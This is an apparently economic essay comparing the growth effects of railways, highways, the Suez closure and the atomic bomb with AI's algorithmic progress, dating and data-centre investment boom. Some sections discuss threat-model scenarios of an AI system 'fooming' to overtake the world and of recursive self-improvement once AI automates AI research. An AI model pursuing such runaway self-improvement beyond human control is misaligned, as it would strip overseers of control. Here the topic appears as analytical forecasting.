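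Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared 1,802 counties between 1860 and 1880. When a county's market access grew by one standard deviation (about 24 per cent) more than others', this raised its manufacturing productivity by 20 per cent. They define productivity as the value of a county's sales minus the cost of its inputs, not as total factor productivity. Sales rose by 19 per cent, spending on labour by 20 per cent and spending on materials by 18 per cent. The gain came from additional factories, each of which produced more value than it used up. Factories did not grow larger on average or become noticeably better at turning inputs into goods.

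The national gain depends on where the extra inputs came from. If a mill in Illinois hires workers from an equally constrained mill in Ohio, the Ohio mill loses what the Illinois mill gains. The country gains if the workers come from a place where they were adding less to output, or from abroad. Hornbeck and Rotemberg therefore calculate the loss without railways under two extreme assumptions about population.

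In the first, the American population stays the same size, people crowd into places near water, and national productivity, in their sense, is 5.5 per cent lower. Adding the higher cost of transport, Fogel's 2.7 per cent, brings the loss to about 8 per cent, three times his figure.

In the second case, real wages stay the same and the population adjusts through lower immigration and slower growth. The United States then has 66 per cent fewer people in 1890, and GDP is 26.7 per cent lower. A short calculation accounts for most of this loss. For each dollar of sales, firms added about 13 cents of value beyond the cost of their inputs. Total sales were 1.6 times GDP because firms also sell materials to one another. Without railways, the average county would use only about a third as many inputs, a fall of 1.11 in logarithms. Multiplying 0.132, 1.6 and 1.11 gives a fall of 0.234 in the logarithm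 of GDP, or about 21 per cent. The rest comes from differences between counties.

The 26.7 per cent covers only the lost surplus over the cost of inputs, not the whole fall in output, which would be large in a country with a third of its actual population. It also does not measure how much railways raised workers' living standards, because the scenario assumes that the remaining workers would be just as well off. The first scenario is more relevant to living standards. With the population unchanged, real wages would be 33 per cent lower, because workers would have less usable land and pay more for goods.

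### One network, many answers

| Estimate for 1890 | What happens without railways | Loss (% of national output) |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel, farm goods, with extra canals and better roads | People also use new canals and roads | 1.8 |
| Fogel, farm goods | Boats and wagons carry the goods, and remote farmland goes out of use | 2.7 |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck, published version | Farmland loses 60 per cent of its value | 3.2 |
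| Fogel, all freight | Boats and wagons carry the goods | 4.7 |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Firms shrink or move, population unchanged | 5.5, plus transport costs |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Same, but population a third lower | 14, plus transport costs |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Same, but real wages unchanged and population two-thirds lower | 26.7, plus transport costs |

In the lecture *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, Hornbeck (2025) compares estimates of 2.7, 3.2 and 27 per cent, and argues that treating the social saving as an upper limit wrongly implied that no single technology could contribute much to growth. Hornbeck is right that the social saving is not an upper limit, but the case for the 27 per cent estimate is weaker than the case against 2.7 per cent.

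The larger figures depend on how much more firms could have produced than they did. Without this gap, Hornbeck and Rotemberg's extra loss would be zero. They measured the gap only in manufacturing and assumed that farms in the same county had a similar one. If farms and other businesses outside manufacturing had no gap, the loss would fall from 26.7 to 16.5 per cent. The paper's 99 per cent confidence interval of 24.7 to 26.9 per cent allows only for errors in measuring the gaps, not for doubts about the model. Assumptions about migration matter even more. The middle estimate of 14 per cent assumes that, without railways, America would have lacked its foreign-born residents and the white American-born children of foreign-born parents.

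The largest figure happens to be about ten times Fogel's, the same multiple David suggested in 1969, but it does not confirm David's argument because Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that larger factories are no cheaper to run. Allowing for firms with market power does not always raise the estimate this much. Leunig reports that when Crafts did so for Britain in the late 1990s, the gain from cheaper transport rose by only about 10 per cent. The American figure is probably so much larger because railways in the model bring in an enormous amount of additional labour and materials.

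The studies agree more about canals. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that Fogel's canals would have recovered only 12 per cent of the loss, almost the same share as in the farmland study. Railways that charged twice as much in 1890 would have been a much better substitute than canals, reducing the loss from 26.7 per cent to 8.7 per cent.

### The network and the link of 1869

On 10 May 1869 two companies joined their tracks at Promontory Summit in Utah, completing the first railway across the American West to California. This date is the strongest candidate in railway history for a turning point in American growth. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model allows a rough test. In the version that holds real wages constant, they estimate how much lower productivity would have been in 1890 if companies had stopped building railways at various earlier dates.

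| Railways available in 1890 | Loss compared with the full network (%) | Added by the next period's building (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 4.4 (up to 1850) |
| Those built by 1850 | 22.3 | 6.7 (1850s) |
| Those built by 1860 | 15.6 | 5.7 (1860s) |
| Those built by 1870 | 9.9 | 7.3 (1870s) |
| Those built by 1880 | 2.6 | 2.6 (1880s) |

No decade supplied much more than a quarter of the total. The 1860s supplied about a fifth, and that share includes every other line opened that decade. Even on the measure most favorable to railways, everything built after 1850 added 22.3 points over forty years, or a little more than half a point a year.

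The order of counting affects these figures, just as it affects the division of credit between motors and factories. The line to California was useful to a New York merchant in 1869 because other companies had already built tracks from the East Coast to the Missouri River. Lines that opened in the 1870s made it more useful, but the table counts that gain under the 1870s. By 1890, several railways crossed the West, so closing the first one would have done much less harm than in 1870.

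Short railway lines that replaced wagons saved far more per ton than the famous long-distance trunk lines. Leunig cites the economic historian Albert Fishlow, who found that the main trunk lines supplied only 8 per cent of the railways' social saving before the Civil War. These lines carried a great deal of freight, but mostly along routes that already had good canals.

Railways had also changed farming before 1869. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) links at least a quarter, and possibly two-thirds or more, of the increase in the Midwest's cultivable land during the 1850s to the arrival of railways.

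Overall American growth shows no obvious jump to match any one of these openings. According to Guinnane and Wright, David pieced together scattered evidence on output before the Civil War and found no sharp break in growth. Later researchers lean more towards an acceleration in the 1850s. Over the whole century, growth in output per head rose only from 1.1 to 1.6 per cent a year, and most of that rise came from greater use of labour, land and capital. Cheap transport would encourage this kind of growth, but the timing does not identify railways as the cause.

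### American highways

The interstate highways raise the same problem. Congress approved their main funding in 1956, and most of the system was complete by the early 1970s. American productivity growth slowed sharply around 1973. In *Roads to Prosperity?* (1999), the economist John Fernald asked whether the slowdown was connected to the end of this construction.

National figures alone cannot show whether new roads raised productivity, because much else changed around 1973. Fernald therefore compared industries. If roads raise productivity, industries that use many vehicles should gain the most while the network is growing, and their productivity growth should slow the most when construction slows. Fernald found this pattern. But these industries also burn more fuel, so the comparison must rule out the rise in oil prices that began in 1973 as the cause.

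Fernald concluded that the road building of the 1950s and 1960s gave productivity a one-time boost but did not offer a way to keep it growing quickly. The first interstate network connected the country's main cities, but a second one beside it would save drivers much less time. A level effect like this, spread over about two decades, will look like faster growth while it lasts. It also has no single date, because the 1956 highway law came before nearly all of the gains, and the boost was fading by the time crews had finished most of the roads.

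### The closure of the Suez Canal

A sudden interruption gives much better evidence about a single transport link. In June 1967, war between Israel and its neighbours closed the Suez Canal, which stayed shut until June 1975. Ships travelling between Bombay and London had to sail around Africa, which lengthened the voyage by more than half. Ships travelling between New York and London were unaffected.

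The economist James Feyrer used this difference in *Distance, Trade, and Income*, a 2009 working paper published in 2021. He compared trade between the same pairs of countries before, during and after the closure. A shared language or colonial past could not explain the changes, because neither changed when the canal closed in 1967 or reopened in 1975. Trade fell between countries whose sea routes became longer. The effect of distance was about half as large as economists usually find when they compare near and distant trading partners at one point in time, probably because distant countries also differ in other ways that discourage trade. Countries that lost more trade because of the closure also lost income relative to the others.

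The dates are informative because the closure was abrupt, affected some countries much more than others and later ended. Most of the countries had no part in the war, so the state of their economies did not cause the closure. The railway to California had none of these advantages, because merchants and settlers knew for years that it was coming, its builders expected it to attract business, and it had no comparable eight-year closure.

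Even so, the Suez dates do not mark a turning point in world growth, or in the growth of any one country. Feyrer's method removes whatever happened to all countries in the same year, including much of the effect of the 1973 oil crisis. This isolates the canal's effect, but it also removes any effect the closure had on every country equally. The comparison of American counties has the same limitation. It can show that a county with better market access grew faster than others, but not how much the whole country gained. To estimate the national gain, Hornbeck and Rotemberg had to assume how many people would have lived in America without railways, and changing that assumption alone moved their estimate from 5.5 to 26.7 per cent.

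## Is advanced AI one invention or many?

Modern AI is harder to date than a railway line. People who want a single date usually choose one of four, each tied to a different part of the technology.

| Date | Event | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Researchers hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College under the name "artificial intelligence" | The research field |
| 2012 | AlexNet, an image-recognition program, wins a major contest by a wide margin | Training neural networks on graphics chips with large sets of data |
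| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | The network design behind most current systems |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Use by the general public |

The last three events also combined older parts. AlexNet combined a kind of network that dated from the 1980s with chips made for video games and a training set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. The transformer relies on attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh each word in a passage against the others. Researchers had used attention for translation since 2014. ChatGPT ran on a later version of a model that OpenAI had offered to programmers since 2020. In Schumpeter's terms, the transformer's publication in 2017 marks an invention, while ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is closer to the start of diffusion.

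### What a language model depends on

ChatGPT and its successors are language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To build one, a developer needs a network design, a training method that adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters), an enormous amount of text, and thousands of chips with software that uses them efficiently. The developer then trains the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Engineers then connect it to tools such as web search and build a product around it. Nobody could train the network at a useful size without the chips, and if developers skipped the further training, the model would often continue a user's question instead of answering it.

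Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, roughly estimates how much different innovations contributed to making language models cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy can train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes disclaims any expertise in training such models. They also leave out changes that did more than cut costs, such as the methods that let a model handle long documents or reason at length before answering.

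### A few large gains

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures one part of this, the training algorithms, much more carefully. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute (the amount of calculation) needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

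Researchers began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. A newer way of encoding word order had made training 1.44 times as efficient, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) 1.67 times, and moving the normalisation step within the network 1.87 times. Different schedules for slowing the adjustments during training hardly mattered. With all the tested changes combined, including the switch to the transformer itself, the small model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

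Removing parts one at a time also exaggerates what each contributed, because the separate losses together exceed the whole gain, as they did with motors and factory layouts. Judging by their separate effects, four of the newer parts should together have improved efficiency 3.55-fold, but reverting all four at once showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing else fits it.

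To explain the missing factor, they trained both designs at a range of sizes. In each case the error fell with compute according to a power law:

error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as C^0.28. It nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C and grows almost fiftyfold with a millionfold increase.

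Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute that developers used for leading models in 2023. They could then account for a 3,360-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, the table's last column gives shares of the logarithm.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
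| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second change corrected a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The two recommendations give similar results for small models, so the mistake wasted much compute only as models grew.

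The figure of 3,360 is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the leading models of 2023 used more than ten thousand times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would be between 485 and 35,860, even with the curves anchored to a measured result. The two large changes account for most of the total throughout that range, but there may be other large changes. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large training runs, and rising with compute.

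These results support dating modern AI to 2017, since one invention, the transformer, accounts for nearly three quarters of the measured gain. But most of that gain came later, as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. For a very small model, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

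The apparent speed of progress also depends on the comparison. If a developer trained the same kind of transformer every year with more compute and invented nothing, the developer's algorithms would seem to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but would show no improvement against an ordinary transformer. A growth accountant would likewise have to choose between crediting the people who invented the transformer in 2017 and crediting the chipmakers and investors who made it so much more valuable.

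### Many small gains

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, seems to show the opposite pattern. Contestants try to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. About 20 records produced this 15-fold gain, an average speed-up of roughly 15 per cent each. The changes included a new optimiser called Muon, less precise arithmetic in one layer, extra connections that skip layers, and limits on how much preceding text the model uses early in training.

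METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records up to March 2026, when the time had reached 1.43 minutes. By then, 36 people had contributed to a 31-fold speed-up. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas that contestants adapted contributed 3.0, and ideas they invented for the contest contributed 1.6. Fairly shallow changes mattered a great deal. One contestant gained 30 per cent mainly by switching to a newly released software library, although writing that library had taken sophisticated work.

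The contest's results are consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because its rules exclude the largest changes. Every contestant starts with a transformer, trains a model of about the same size and uses the same data. In a separate analysis, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates that algorithms for models of this size improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. None of the contest's innovations clearly became much more valuable with scale, and some probably work only on small models. Muon is a partial exception, because developers have adopted it for much larger models such as Kimi K2.

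The starting year matters as much as the rules. A study that starts in 2012 attributes most of the progress to one network design, the transformer. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), published by Dwarkesh Podcast, starts in 2019, when the transformer was already standard. Patel and Han took published training recipes and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. Better data, which took thousands of hours of filtering web pages, made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

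Data and recipes also showed little sign of depending on each other. Adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. This counts against treating all of AI as one tightly linked bundle, at least for small models. But Patel and Han argue that better recipes mainly helped by making larger training runs possible. Large runs can fail because the adjustments to the parameters grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. A comparison at small, fixed amounts of compute does not measure the value of preventing these failures, so recipes may depend much more on chips than on data.

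### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of advances

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI system might "foom", or improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought foom was unlikely because he believed innovation consists mostly of small improvements by many different people. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into the design of a mind could matter far more, and pointed out that a modest change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Hanson replied that this was a one-time gain, which came from humans' new ability to accumulate culture.

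Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large pieces. Lumpiness matters to him because it affects who benefits. A team that finds a very large piece might leave everyone else behind, but if progress consists of thousands of small pieces, no team can find most of them, so even rapid change would spread across the world.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and built a stronger player. The new system was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two, whereas Hanson had expected capable AI to need many specialised components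 from many companies. Progress had also been fast, with the best programs going from losing to professionals to being far better than them in about two years.

Hanson answered that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. AlphaGo Zero added one more, but most practical problems still required complicated combinations of tools. In a 2018 post, Hanson added that one large advance in AI, like one large earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

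Hanson also proposed a test using citation counts. In most academic disciplines, the number of citations a paper receives, divided by the average for its field and year, follows nearly the same distribution. If machine learning advanced in unusually large pieces, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. He expected no such concentration. He acknowledged that the test could fail because citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its contribution.

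Two later studies come close to this test, but neither carries it out. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares papers that use AI with other papers in the same scientific disciplines. In every discipline examined, citations are more unequal among the AI papers, with the top fifth receiving about 80 per cent. This is some evidence against Hanson's expectation, but it mostly concerns scientists who apply AI, and he asked about people who improve it. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers AI research. The most-cited papers in machine learning and computer vision have far more citations than those in other branches of AI, and the paper that introduced the transformer has more than 20,000. But the study includes no fields outside AI, and raw citation counts are higher in any field that publishes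 more.

Gundlach and colleagues' results are better evidence, and they partly support both sides. A single design, the transformer, supplied 72 per cent of the measured gain and now handles translation, programming and mathematics, which favours Yudkowsky. But Google published the transformer, so everyone could use it, and the design's advantage grew over years as many companies bought chips. Language models also learned from an enormous stock of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had done without such accumulated knowledge. AI progress has therefore been lumpier than Hanson expected, but no team has gained the runaway lead he thought lumpiness would bring.

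### The atomic bomb

A reader of Hanson's post objected that small improvements can add up to a sudden event. Physicists and engineers made many advances before the first atomic bomb, but none of these advances alone produced a nuclear explosion. Once all of them were in place, the yield went from zero to about 22,000 tons of TNT.

The last steps mattered so much because of how nuclear chain reactions work. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split others. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) splits, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the chain can keep growing until the material blows itself apart. When k is 1.1, the number of splits per round grows about 14,000-fold in a hundred rounds. Engineers can therefore spend years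 raising k with little visible result before a slightly larger or denser piece of metal makes a bomb.

A technology can thus be a bundle of innovations and still have an exact date. In this case that date is 16 July 1945, when the bundle was complete, though it doesn't show which innovation was responsible.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns against confusing two sudden changes, the start of a chain reaction and the jump in the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It attributes the jump mainly to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction itself.

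The jump largely disappears when the explosives are compared by cost instead of weight. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding its much larger development cost. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, economic growth depends on what things cost, so even an invention dated as clearly as the atomic bomb might not produce a visible jump in economic efficiency.

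The power laws for language models contain no such threshold, since error falls smoothly as compute rises. But a smooth improvement can make a task feasible quite suddenly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will almost never succeed. At 99 per cent it succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent of the time. However, jobs differ in length and in how much a mistake matters, so they would become feasible in different years. AI would have a date like the bomb's only if many jobs became feasible at about the same time, or if one of them mattered much more than the rest.

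### Would anyone know when AGI arrived?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that AI has no such threshold. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025, after OpenAI released a model called o3 and some commentators described it as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary widely.

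Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI would differ from the atomic bomb, whose explosion proved that it worked and whose use soon helped to end a war. People already disagree about whether AGI exists. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Even if everyone agreed on a definition, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would change little by itself, because businesses would still need products, trained staff, new ways of working and suitable laws. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this process to take decades. They add that steam power alone was not enough to start the Industrial Revolution, since the Roman Empire had steam power and did not industrialize.

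The essay's most original argument is about definitions of AGI. Some definitions refer to its effects, such as OpenAI's 2018 phrase about systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system does this depends on what people allow it to do and on how firms reorganise around it, so nobody can establish it in a laboratory on the day of release. Under this kind of definition, which matters most to the economy, people could recognise AGI only after those effects appeared. Other definitions refer to what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands, and researchers have no reliable way to observe that. The rest refer to test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

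The contrast with the bomb is less sharp than they suggest. Commenters on the LessWrong post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* pointed out that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs even in 1948 and did not mass-produce them until after 1950. Factories had to make the material for each bomb. A company can copy a finished AI model almost for free, which avoids that delay, but users still have to retrain their staff.

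Some of the essay's remarks about models are now out of date. In May 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that o3 could handle only tasks in which mistakes do little harm, that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, and that systems of this design could not learn new skills from experience without further training. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the model Claude. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI.

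Kapoor and Narayanan quoted a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, which included proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult programs from scratch. Models now do the first and much of the second, but people still disagree about whether AI has reached the threshold. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field only by 2030. This disagreement supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AGI has no observable starting date, although they underestimated how soon some of the abilities would arrive.

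The best reply is that AI research itself may have a threshold, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. Suppose machines do a share m of the work of AI research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − m) times as fast, which is 10 times when m is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99. The same formula describes the dying chain reaction, and here too the last few per cent add more than all the earlier ones combined. If AI took over the final human tasks, people would no longer limit the pace, and each improved system could help to build the next. The real speed-up would be smaller, because the formula ignores chips and experiments, which take time even for a very clever researcher.

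Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They list obstacles such as slow data collection, limited compute and researchers' tendency to crowd into popular ideas, but they concede that AI might still improve itself without limit, which could cause some sudden effects. They therefore recommend early-warning systems for self-improvement, which they regard as separate from AGI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

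Thinking of new ways to train models seems to be one of the last tasks left to humans. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect let AI agents work on the NanoGPT contest for two weeks. The agents did about 10,000 training runs and beat the human record they had started from. They were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to invent new ones and needed fresh human records to keep improving. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and the other 2 per cent. If later models close that gap, the company that trains them could probably date the change from its own research records, perhaps years before economists could find it in output figures.

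## How does the AI building boom compare with past projects?

Advanced AI has no agreed starting date, but spending on the data centres that run it is fairly easy to follow because most of it comes from a few companies that publish their accounts. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion for the full year. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) calls the boom "the biggest capital project in human history". That may be true in dollars, but as a share of the American economy, the boom has only just reached the average yearly pace of the railway age, and its total to date is far smaller.

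### Dollars, shares and totals

Ranking projects by dollars spent favours recent ones, even after adjusting for inflation, because the economy has grown so much. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, a post on an investor's blog, estimates that American railway spending in 1870 was $18 billion in 2025 dollars, or 6 per cent of GDP at the time. The four companies now spend $18 billion in about eight days. Share of GDP is a better guide to how much of its output a country gave up to build something.

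The table therefore shows average yearly spending as a percentage of US GDP, and the sum of those yearly percentages. The figures for railways, electrification, telecoms and AI up to 2032 come from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The row for AI since 2022 uses company accounts and forecasts collected in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). For the bomb and the moon landing, the table spreads total costs of about $2 billion and $26 billion over the years in which the government spent the money.

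| Project | Years | Average per year (% of GDP) | Yearly percentages added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–90 | 2.4 | 62 |
| Electrification | 1905–25 | 1.1 | 23 |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–45 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–92 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Apollo programme | 1961–72 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Telecoms | 1996–2003 | 0.8 | 6 |
| AI, five largest investors | 2022–26 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| AI, projected | 2025–32 | 2.8 | 22 |

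AI spending has risen so fast that its average understates the current pace, which Wachter and Wachter put at 2.4 per cent of GDP in 2026. If Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is right, total spending by 2032 will be close to that on electrification and about a third of that on the railways. The projection assumes that developers add 200 gigawatts of data centres, the most their announced plans would allow and four times the capacity installed today. But analysts expect a similar pace. Their consensus is roughly 3 per cent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Slok (2026) in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing*.

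The interstate figure comes from charts that Fin Moorhouse published in April 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a much higher figure, 1.6 per cent of GDP a year between 1956 and 1973. That comes to about $230 billion in the prices of the time. But the government's final estimate of the entire system's cost, made in 1991, was $129 billion, so the higher figure probably includes other roads.

Moorhouse also follows the railways over a longer period of 71 years, in which the yearly shares of American output spent on them add up to about 207 per cent, or roughly two years' output. The total for data centres had reached 3.3 per cent by the end of 2025. At 3 per cent a year, it would not match the railways' total until the 2090s.

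Short, intense projects tend to rank higher when projects are compared by their peak year. The investor's post ranks them this way, with the interstates at 2.0 per cent of GDP, AI at 1.6, telecoms at 1.2, the Manhattan Project at 0.9 and Apollo at 0.7. Several of these figures are not really comparable. The Manhattan figure matches the cost of the whole project divided by a single year's GDP, and the Apollo figure matches NASA's entire budget for 1966. The railway peak is also doubtful, since the historian Liaquat Ahamed puts the boom of the 1870s at only 2–3 per cent of GDP (Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*).

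The comparison depends just as much on what counts as AI spending. Wachter and Wachter's totals cover all of the five companies' investment worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses. The companies already invested $155 billion in 2022. If only the increase since then counts as AI, the total in the table falls from 5.5 to about 3 per cent. Companies also define investment differently. For the same five companies in 2025, Wachter and Wachter report $381 billion, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports nearly $500 billion, partly because it consistently adds new finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like purchases.

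Official American statistics allow an even wider range of estimates. Companies were spending about $42 billion a year on data-centre construction in early 2026, according to Apricitas (2026), but such figures leave out the servers inside (Our World in Data, 2026). Adding computers and all business software brings the total to more than $1 trillion, or 3.5 per cent of GDP, although firms would have bought much of that software anyway. Epoch AI's method falls between these extremes. It counts construction, networking equipment and only the computer spending above its 2015–22 trend.

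Economists who compare the rise in investment, instead of its level, also reach opposite conclusions. In *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) find the AI boom "not particularly large by historical standards". The rise was about 1 per cent of GDP, half the dot-com rise in information technology investment and less than a fifth the size of Japan's property boom in the 1980s. Slok calculates a rise of 2.5 percentage points between 2023 and 2027, against 0.4 points for telecoms in the late 1990s and 2.2 for American housing before 2005. Aldasoro and colleagues stopped at mid-2025, counted only data centres and factories for computer equipment, and compared them with technology investment by every kind of firm. Slok counted all investment by the big cloud companies, added two years of forecasts and used only telecoms for the dot-com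 comparison.

### A single test or a growing network

One test could show whether the Manhattan Project or Apollo had met its goal. The bomb worked in its first test, and two astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 and came home safely four days later. The government was the only customer, so neither project's success depended on millions of people changing how they worked. Apollo could also end, and its last crew flew to the Moon in 1972.

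American railways grew over decades and had no single completion date. The network had 9,000 miles of track in 1850, 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 at its peak in 1916, according to Wachter and Wachter. Each line was useful when it opened and became more useful as farmers, shops and other lines adapted to it. Power grids grew in the same way, and factory owners took decades to make good use of them.

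A large training run has more in common with Apollo. A company sets a budget, assembles the chips and finishes the calculation, often within months, and can then test the model. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that training can take place far from users, wherever there is enough cheap power. But a good test score brings in no money by itself, and the companies have not agreed on a result after which they would stop. They usually start on the next model straight away.

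Running a finished model for its users, called inference, is more like operating a railway. Many of the data centres that do this have to be near cities so that answers arrive quickly, and they pay off only as customers find uses for them. Companies can often use the same chips for training and inference, so nobody can divide the boom neatly between the two.

The boom is also closer to the railways in how companies pay for it. Taxpayers funded the bomb and the moon landing, and NASA never had to earn the money back, but the AI companies do. The free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies, the cash left after investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how outside investors now own many of the buildings and lease them to the companies, which spreads the risk but makes it harder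 to see who would bear the losses.

### Chips wear out faster than track

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, power connections for $0.4 billion and computer equipment for $5.6 billion, so about two-thirds of the money goes into the shortest-lived part. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, and its data centres seven to 40. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value every year, so companies will replace most of today's hardware within four years. By contrast, railway track from the 1880s was still economically viable in the 1920s, and locomotives and wagons lasted 20 to 40 years, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

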